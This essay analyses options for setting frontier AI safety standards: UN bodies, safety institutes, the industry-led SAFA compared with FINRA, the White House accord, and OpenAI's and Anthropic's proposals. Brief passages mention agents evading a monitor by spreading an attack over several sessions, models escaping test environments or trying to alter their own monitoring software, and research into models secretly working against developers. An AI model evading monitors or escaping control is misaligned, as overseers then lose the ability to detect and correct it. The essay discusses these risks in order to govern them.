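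The UN General Assembly created a more formal body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Candidates apply through an open call, the secretary-general proposes a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members from it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's annual report should inform policy without prescribing it.

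The UN General Assembly approved the panel's first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against. The American delegate said that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. If American developers and regulators ignore the panel's findings, it will be hard to base a common standard on them.

The AI safety institutes are closer to writing standards, because their staff test models. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name, which drops the word "safety", fits a body that works on how to measure danger and leaves each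 government to decide how much to accept.

Members have run joint exercises to check whether different institutes get the same result from the same model. In the first, small differences in test setup affected the scores. In a later exercise covering ten languages, safeguards often worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, and people needed to check the work of AI models that graded the answers. In tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the institutes found that technical settings could affect the results.

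The governments of A and C could both license models that answer up to 2% of restricted questions, but the two limits would differ in practice if their institutes ran the test differently. Scientists can fix much of this problem without deciding what the percentage should be.

### Three ways to involve the institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups in which the institutes could help write standards. It rates each on how quickly it could respond to new developments, how widely others would accept its work, and how much technical expertise it would have.

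| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
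| The AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (explaining how a model works) |

A group whose members have similar values and interests could move fast, but China might reject rules it had no part in writing. Talks between the United States and China would include the two countries with the leading developers and might ease the race between them, but would leave out most of the world. The paper suggests starting with incident plans because they could build trust. China had no formal safety institute at the time, so one of its existing research organizations would have had to take part.

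The ISO and IEC committee had 39 participating countries and 26 observers in 2024, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. But it typically revises its standards only every five years. Most of its members are general standards organizations with little expertise in AI, so they rely on advice from people in their own countries, including people in industry. The paper suggests that the institutes could advise them and represent the public interest.

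The groups could work in parallel. For example, the Seoul signatories could quickly agree on a threshold, then submit it to ISO and IEC, where other countries could object to it or improve it. This would win wider acceptance, but ISO might take years to finish, and by then the institutes might have replaced the threshold.

The ratings are the paper's judgements, and some now look weaker. Its case for the first group depends on the signatories having similar goals, but the United States has since joined neither the September Call nor the Paris Declaration. In 2024 most institutes also had no mandate to write standards, so their governments would have had to give them one, along with more staff.

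### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Critics object that scientists have no special authority to make the value judgement in a safety limit, and radiation protection supports them. If every dose carries some risk, scientists can't identify a safe one, and setting any limit above zero means accepting some deaths. In 1991 the NRC set its limit so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in other industries. The comparison is reasonable, but it was a choice, and a comparison with only the safest industries would have led to a lower limit.

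Supporters of delegation can answer that scientists should describe the choices and governments should make them. At the earlier benchmark scores of 4%, 2% and 0.5%, the chance of at least one restricted answer in twenty independent attempts would be about 56%, 33% and 10%, respectively. A committee could publish these figures, and ministers could choose a limit and defend it to voters.

But the committee would still make part of the choice. If the scientists assumed two hundred attempts, even C's model would give at least one answer about 63% of the time. Ministers who saw only that figure might ask for a far stricter limit. The safety factor for ractopamine had a similar effect, since dividing by 10 would have allowed a daily dose five times as high as dividing by 50. A committee can reduce this problem by showing how its results change under different assumptions, and by letting governments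 ask for results under other assumptions.

Radiation workers know about their exposure and are paid for the work, but if C's model helped someone cause an epidemic, most of the victims would never have heard of the test or had any say in the limit. Elected governments have a stronger claim than a committee to accept that risk on their behalf, although the governments of A, B and C would also be accepting it for people in other countries. This is a reason to leave measurement to scientists and the final limit to governments, and to include countries without frontier developers in the decision.

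### Where independent experts would come from

Scientists who understand frontier models often work for the companies that build them, because those companies have the models and the computing power needed to study them. Others depend on developers for grants or access. The Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop such methods with the firms whose models it would measure.

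A similar problem arose in food safety. The US Food and Drug Administration designed the study of six men jointly with Elanco Animal Health, the company that sponsored it. EFSA later examined the same study and rejected it as a basis for a daily limit. A second group of experts can correct the first, provided both can see the evidence. In AI, that would mean giving a second institute access to the model, or at least to the full test results.

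One remedy is secure access, which would let an institute's staff test a model, including a version without its usual refusals, on the developer's premises or on protected government computers. The institute could then publish the results without revealing how the company built the model. OpenAI's blueprint supports giving CAISI secure computing for classified work and special powers to hire staff. But secure access doesn't solve the secrecy problem that led Trager and colleagues to leave inspections to national regulators. A's government would probably let its own institute test A's model and give other countries only a report, so those countries would have to trust the institute.

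Public money would make experts less dependent on developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since the United States has only about five frontier developers. But even respected bodies can run short of money. In 2012 the paper by the United States and the EU raised the possibility of non-government money for Codex's expert committees, and members agreed that any such money would have to comply with rules protecting the experts' independence. Government funding also brings political pressure. In the executive order on radiation, the president told the NRC which scientific assumption to reconsider, and a president could give CAISI similar instructions.

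Conflict rules can require experts to disclose payments and shares, stay out of decisions about a former employer, or wait before taking a job with a developer. The UN panel relies on disclosure. Stricter rules would exclude more of the people who know how a test can fail, and industry could still influence a committee in other ways. A committee could instead let developers' staff present evidence and answer questions but not vote on the final text. The voting ban would matter most for thresholds, because a small change in one could decide whether a developer may release its model.

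## The case for standards written by the developers

Another option is to let the developers write the standards, since many of the experts already work for them. Supporters argue that developers know their own systems best, can agree on rules before legislatures do, and will write rules that engineers can follow.

Monitoring is a good example. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) says that OpenAI began checking full records of its Astra model's activity, including its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). Whoever writes a rule about this has to know what the records contain, how much computing power checking them all takes, and how many alarms are false. Suppose A's engineers discover that their monitor misses an attack when an agent spreads it over several sessions. They could explain the flaw to B and C, and the three developers could change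 a shared rule within weeks. A statute that described the old monitor would keep requiring it until legislators amended the text. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* also argues that rules prescribing every safeguard could soon become obsolete.

Developers can also warn that a requirement would fail in practice. If a regulator required staff to approve every action an AI agent takes, and the agent took thousands an hour, staff would soon be approving actions without reading them. Engineers who run agents might suggest requiring approval for only the riskiest actions, which would probably prevent more harm.

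Legislatures have been slow. Several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and pre-release tests, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to *United States*, a summary of American requirements by the lawyer Tam. Illinois will require annual independent audits only from 2028. The leading American developers have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, at least a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

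Some people favor private standards because they distrust the government. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, rather than a regulator that the White House controls. The president's instructions to the NRC about small radiation doses show why someone might worry about White House control. But this is an argument for keeping politicians out of standard-setting, and an independent board could do that while also keeping developers out.

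The main difficulty is that a developer who knows enough to write a workable rule also knows how to write one it already passes. Its engineers know which tests their next model is likely to fail and what each safeguard would cost. Officials who know less may not notice when the developer leaves out an expensive test. So the quality of a standard written by developers depends heavily on who else can see the draft, reject it or punish a company that ignores it.

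### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised industry regulator for AI in April, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Google adopted the structure in its own policy framework in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the version that attracted the most support.

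Hassabis wanted a standards body backed by the US government and funded mostly by industry. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rule would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyberattacks and biological threats.

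The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with its direction but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited "people familiar with the matter" who said the three companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeated the report but said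 her outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified it.

The fullest public account of SAFA's functions is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors.

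Accrediting auditors and setting incident rules would be progress. At present, A might report every case of an agent leaving its test environment, while B reports only those that damaged someone else's computers. Nobody could tell from the totals which company had the safer models. If both used the same definition, outsiders could compare the totals.

The same unnamed sources said that in September the working group had also not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which tests models now. Some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources and wanted SAFA to add further tests.

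It also had not settled who could join. The sources expected Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would write the criteria for which models to evaluate. If A, B and C founded such a body, they could set the threshold just low enough to include a smaller rival, D, which would then have to pay to comply with rules it had no part in writing. They could also set it too high, so that D's dangerous model escaped review. Some people in the industry already worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry.

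The list of possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano have the expertise, but METR assesses OpenAI's models and SAFA would accredit assessors. SAFA would need rules to keep advisers out of decisions about their own organizations.

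Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body under federal oversight. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's account of the report. 李 links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Both explanations may be true, and they come from the same unnamed sources. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

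### How FINRA binds brokers

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argued that the success of a FINRA-style body for AI would depend on its design. The comparison with FINRA shows which design choices matter most.

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for securities firms, licenses the people who work in them and watches the markets for manipulation, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Member firms fund it through fees, and it operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets.

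FINRA drafts its own rules but must file them with the SEC. The SEC invites public comment and must approve most significant changes before they take effect. It can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. So brokers can contribute what they know, but they can't adopt a lenient rule if the SEC objects.

FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can bring a case before a hearing panel. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals from the industry. A firm can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

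These penalties work because federal law requires nearly every securities firm that deals with the public to belong to FINRA. Otherwise, a firm could escape a fine by resigning, and a careless firm could save money by never joining. Because membership is required, expulsion usually ends a firm's brokerage business.

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | FINRA's staff and board | The new body, which three developers are setting up |
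| Who approves them | The SEC, for most significant rules | No government agency |
| Who must join | Nearly all securities firms that deal with the public | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry money, under Hassabis's July proposal |

SAFA would therefore copy FINRA's industry membership and rule-writing, but it would lack the government powers that make brokers obey. Suppose SAFA told C to delay a model for three months, and C refused. SAFA could publish its finding, and C might lose some customers, but C could leave SAFA and release the model that day. A and B would know this when they decided whether to accept a delay.

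Hassabis expects companies to submit models for the prestige, because being tested would mark them as leaders. That may explain why C would submit a model, but C would gain that prestige whether or not the model passed. The second stage of his July plan would have solved this problem by requiring models to pass before they could be sold in the United States, which would also have given Chinese developers a reason to submit models they wanted to sell there. A private body can't impose that requirement, so the version that stalled in Washington was much closer to a licence than the one the companies are now planning.

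### The White House accord

Five days after The Information's report, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had objected to new regulation, both led companies that signed. The accord is voluntary and, according to National Law Review, creates no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, although Trump called it "morally binding".

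The companies promised to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for following up on problems. The controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.

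On 3 December officials met the companies to discuss carrying out the accord. The White House listed SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, where the September list had xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the White House announced:

| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Announce a process for implementing internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
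| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 (the companies "will aim" to do this) |

The dates make the accord easier to check. By February 2027 anyone can ask each company who its auditor is and whether the committee has met. The dates give much less guidance on what the auditor or the committee should look for.

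The "minimum internal standards" could mean a single minimum that all six companies adopt or a minimum that each company writes for itself. The second meaning seems more likely, because the standards are called "internal" and there is no shared text. Under that reading, the companies could all have minimum standards without having a common one. For example, A could monitor everything its agents do, B could check one session in twenty, and C could monitor only the models it has released.

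The audit would not remove these differences, because it measures whether each company follows its own rules. Under the accord, auditors assess whether each company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If C intends to check only released models and does so reliably, it can pass even if a dangerous model is running inside the company. The audit could still be useful for finding software that had stopped working or alarms that staff had ignored.

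If all six companies adopted the same written minimum, they would have a common standard for controls. Their auditors would also need the same definition of a failure to compare the results. Even then, the standard would not limit how dangerous a model may be. A company could monitor a model perfectly and still release it after monitoring showed that the model could help someone build a weapon.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the accord. The accord adds that turning its steps into laws or regulations may make sense as the technology develops. The meetings could produce a common minimum standard, and a later law could require it.

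### Who audits the developers

The accord has no rules for auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, identifies this as a serious gap. Credible rules would protect the public, as well as careful auditors who face cheaper competitors that do less work. If C can choose between an auditor who reads every log and one who reads a summary for a tenth of the price, the careful auditor may have to do less or lose the contract. Accreditation could set a minimum amount of work for both.

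OpenAI had already named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. They can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training and publish its findings, though they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

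This arrangement supports the developers' case, because few outsiders get access this deep and OpenAI granted it without waiting for a law. OpenAI was also under pressure. California sued it the same week, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI and the assessors agreed on what the assessors would examine. If Anthropic and Google chose other assessors to study other questions, a regulator would struggle to compare the three companies even if every report were honest.

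### The Appia Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum

The Appia Foundation is working on part of the comparison problem. OpenAI helped found it, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, hosts it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that Appia will turn international standards and existing frameworks into practical criteria that outside assessors can apply. For example, if a broad standard told developers to protect their models against theft, an Appia specification could list the records an assessor should collect to show that they had. An assessor in another country could then reuse that evidence. But Appia's specifications will depend on the standards they translate, so they could show consistently that developers had met a requirement even if that requirement was weak.

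The Frontier Model Forum has a longer record. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to advance safety research, identify good practices and share knowledge with governments and academics. Members must develop and deploy frontier models, as the Forum defines them, and show a strong commitment to safety, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. At the launch, an OpenAI executive said the Forum was "well positioned to act quickly", according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Three years later, its founders' safety frameworks still had different thresholds, and three of the four were planning a new body to set common standards. By July 2026, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum.

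The Forum never aimed to make binding rules, so the lack of them isn't a failure. Still, its history is a reason to doubt that developers will agree on strict standards quickly just because they can meet without legislators. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution.

### Whether industry standards are enough

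Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticized AI companies' self-policing at a conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan. Their objection applies even if A's managers sincerely want a safe model. The managers would lose money by delaying it, while the public would lose only what A's rivals could quickly replace. When evidence is unclear, the managers are therefore likely to accept more risk than the people who would suffer from an accident. The Future of Life Institute judged in July 2026 that the frameworks companies write for themselves had "weak teeth", even though five leading developers had published or updated fuller versions.

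A separate complaint comes from competitors such as Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere later signed the Paris Declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. SAFA could partly address his complaint by giving smaller developers and the public seats on its board. Government approval would address it better, because a regulator could reject a rule that burdened D without making anyone safer. It could also reduce the legal risk to the founders, since American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back products.

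The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the White House accord qualified support. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, values its flexibility and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce the companies' public promises. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so if A announced that it monitored all its agents but checked only one session in twenty, the FTC could bring a case without a new AI law. The prospect of FTC enforcement is the best reply to the criticism that voluntary promises have no force.

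The threat of a lawsuit works only when promises are specific. The FTC would find it hard to show that C had broken a promise to use "robust" controls, so each company has a reason to choose vague words. Londono also notes that the companies choose their own auditors and that the accord leaves the government's role unclear.

OpenAI's Lehane says industry standards would "complement—not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, and he acknowledges that frontier laboratories now "largely set their own rules". He wants the companies to start building standards immediately, with or without government support, including shared rules on when development should slow or stop. In the same statement, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the heads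 of the two companies separately renewed their calls for stricter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause testing or releases.

Those pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes make a real sacrifice without a legal order. But each company decided alone when to stop and when it could restart. A's pause does not bind C, and A may be less willing to pause again if C used the first pause to catch up.

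A voluntary standard could help legislators write a law, since they could adopt tests that developers had already tried. It could also delay a law, because officials may decide that the companies are already handling the problem. The White House has encouraged both those who hope for a law and those who hope to avoid one. It asked the developers to agree among themselves before the government did more, and it signed an accord that mentions future legislation without committing to any.

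Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that recommendations released by California's advisers on 18 November would have the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom had already signed bills to create a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations that assess models. The baseline standards are still only a recommendation. If California adopted them, A, B and C could go on drafting the detailed monitoring rules, but the state would set the minimum those rules had to achieve.

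## The case for national standards that work together

Other governments and companies want each country to write and enforce its own safety rules, and to cooperate on tests, definitions and incident reports. They doubt that a powerful state would let a foreign body decide what its leading developers may build. Suppose an international authority refused to license A's next model while A's government suspected that C was training a stronger one. To comply, A's government would have to risk a military and economic setback on the decision of officials it could not dismiss. It might well let A go ahead, and the authority would lose its most important member. A modest agreement could therefore prevent more harm than a strict one if powerful states were more likely to keep to it.

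Some Americans also object on constitutional grounds. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), a commentary in the conservative outlet The Blaze, argues that the US Constitution does not constrain foreign governments, so a multinational regime could bring in restrictions on what AI systems may say. This worry applies more to rules about misinformation than to a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Still, a body that regulates weapons risks could later seek to regulate speech.

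National governments can already act, and Washington has done so without a treaty or a licensing statute. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models kept them unavailable until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Around the same time, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

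The administration had no written standard. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staff member, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. A developer could spend millions on safeguards without knowing whether they would count. National regulators would use their powers better if they had agreed tests, which countries could develop together.

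Different rules also let countries compare results. If A's government made developers wait before using a new model for AI research, and B's government instead placed independent evaluators inside companies, officials could later see which rule caught more problems and what each cost. A single standard adopted today would commit every country to the same guess about what works. American states have begun to experiment this way, since Illinois will require outside audits and California does not.

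Learning by trying different rules in different countries works badly for rare disasters, because an epidemic that one country's rule failed to prevent would also kill people elsewhere. Countries would have to learn from smaller failures, such as agents escaping their test environments, and they could compare those only if they defined and counted them the same way.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared measurements

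OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, asked the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models. Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take on more of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI said fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet, but warned that people could lose control of research they no longer understood.

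InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek account of OpenAI's proposal for international safety standards, lists the problems the company wanted to solve: countries have different rules for testing and reporting, they struggle to coordinate when each acts separately, and expertise in frontier models is unevenly spread. Under the proposal, CAISI and national industry bodies would set the standards, building on the work of safety institutes in ten other countries.

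*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes three areas that the standards could cover. One is progress toward recursive self-improvement, including how much autonomous research happens inside a company. At present, company A might count every experiment that an AI system ran, while company B counted only those the system also designed. B would then look more cautious even if the two companies worked identically.

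Another area is human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person. An AI system's attempt to change the software that monitors it would be an obvious trigger. The last area is incidents, which developers would classify by common severity levels. NDTV Profit reports that the standards could also set common reporting thresholds, so that regulators in Japan and Canada would hear about the same kinds of failure.

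OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether and how to write them into law.

Besides shared measurements, a licensing authority needs to decide how much risk is acceptable, make developers wait while it examines the evidence, and be able to refuse a license. OpenAI's plan would improve the evidence and leave the rest to governments, some of which might do nothing. The company cited aviation as a field where countries share technical standards and keep their national authority. But an airline can't fly passengers without a certificate from its national regulator, and OpenAI's plan has no such approval step.

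OpenAI does want binding rules at home. Earlier that month it had asked Congress for mandatory requirements, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The two requests are consistent if only a national legislature can bind a developer. But together they would bind American developers without binding a rival whose government adopted only the measurements.

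By 30 November OpenAI had gone further, and Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, were proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each capability threshold. This resembles a licence condition, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the company did not settle how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have.

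### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic's draft bill, which the company circulated in Congress in autumn 2026, is a more detailed example of a national standard. It turns a framework that Anthropic published in June into legal text. According to Baker Botts, the framework would cover only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. It would not cover a small company that trained an equally dangerous model cheaply, and falling computing costs make that more likely.

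Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to The News International. An evaluator who wanted another contract might still hesitate to report problems.

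An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department. Only the department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. The judge would have to find a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As Baker Botts summarises the draft, a judge could not halt a model for helping someone make a chemical weapon.

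Suppose an evaluator found that C's model answered 4% of restricted biology questions. The department would have to connect that score to a foreseeable attack in the near future, even if it knew of nobody planning one. A licensing authority could refuse the same model simply because C had not shown it was safe. Unclear evidence would therefore tend to lead to release under the draft bill and delay under licensing.

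The narrow test does protect developers from unexplained restrictions like those of June 2026, and a judge would normally have to give reasons. But the company that wrote it would be one of those it binds, and Anthropic's chief executive soon asked for stricter rules. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation, which WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, describe. They differ from the draft bill in several ways:

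| Question | Draft bill | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | Government agencies or organizations they license, plus evaluators with "employee-like access" |
| What justifies blocking a model? | A near-term risk of mass harm from a listed cause | Reaching a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security |
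| What can the government block? | Release or use | Training or deployment |
| Can a new model help build its successor at once? | No waiting period reported | Only after 60 to 90 days |
| What happens to state laws? | Federal law overrides some of them | States may set stricter rules |

The outline is much closer to a licence. thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents the principles as a minimum. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts argue even these rules would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that people cannot control. Congress could find the weaker proposal easier to adopt because Anthropic has already written it as a bill.

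### How one country's law could spread

A national law can change what developers do abroad without a treaty. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible "London Effect", in which British law would influence foreign companies. If Britain required a biological-weapons test before A could sell its model there, A could run the test once and give the results to any other regulator that asked. Governments without the experts to write their own law could copy Britain's.

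Caputo and colleagues recommended that the law cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain, wherever those companies were based. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. Robert Trager, the first author of the IAIO proposal, also co-authored these recommendations, so a person can support both an international body and strong national laws. Britain has made little progress with the bill, and the government's September 2026 update on AI did not list one.

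The American standards would build on state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* explains that OpenAI's "reverse federalism" would write laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. Anthropic's draft also borrows language from California's laws, and its 50-person threshold resembles the one in SB 53. A threshold that California legislators chose could therefore enter federal law and later other countries' laws. Amodei wrote in June that most of his recommendations for the United States were relevant to the rest of the world too.

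Weak laws can spread in the same way. If Congress adopted the draft bill's test, a developer could cite it as normal practice whenever another government proposed something stricter. Brennan, Kak and Myers West warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (2025) that a federal standard written by industry could displace state laws and stop states from setting stricter rules. That would also end the experiments that make it useful for states to have different rules.

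### The governments that prefer national rules

Japan supports cooperation without a single rule. According to Libnanews (2026), Takaichi stressed that states could monitor models differently, and after the Paris meeting called for countries to exchange more information on evaluating risks and pointed to the expertise of Japan's safety institute.

The US government goes further and opposes international regulation. Brennan and colleagues, who are critics of the administration, write that at international meetings in early 2025 it portrayed global regulation as an attack on American companies. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's September 2026 call for developers, and eventually countries, to coordinate a slower pace, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump has also argued that strict rules could let China catch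 up, although his government has agreed to talks with China about AI.

OpenAI's September proposal would require little of a government with these views, because Washington could lead the work on measurements without adopting any of them as law. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* reports that the company appealed to national interest, arguing that the United States would either shape the global framework or watch a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" emerge.

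### Whether measurement has to come first

Critics who accept every shared test can still object that countries would set different limits. Suppose developers A, B and C ran the same test of whether staff could monitor a model, and each model failed one time in twenty. A's government might block the release, B's might ask for a repair, and C's might only publish the score. A would fall behind C, and people in A's country would still face the danger from C's model.

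OpenAI's own argument supports this objection. OpenAI says common standards would let developers take precautions without falling behind rivals, and it cites what it gave up by pausing in September, when it could not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. With shared measurements, OpenAI would have known what its rivals were doing, but the measurements would not have made those rivals pause too.

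The reply is that governments can't agree on a limit until they can measure what it limits. OpenAI, for example, wants to base thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because the company calculates them with internal code. If a treaty fixed a perplexity limit now, C could make its model much more capable through better reasoning while staying within it.

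Thresholds based on capability need better measurement first, but other rules need much less of it. Governments could agree today on how many days a developer must wait before using a new model to help build the next one, or on minimum security for model weights. They would have to define which models the rules cover and when the waiting period starts, but they would not need a precise score for how dangerous a model is.

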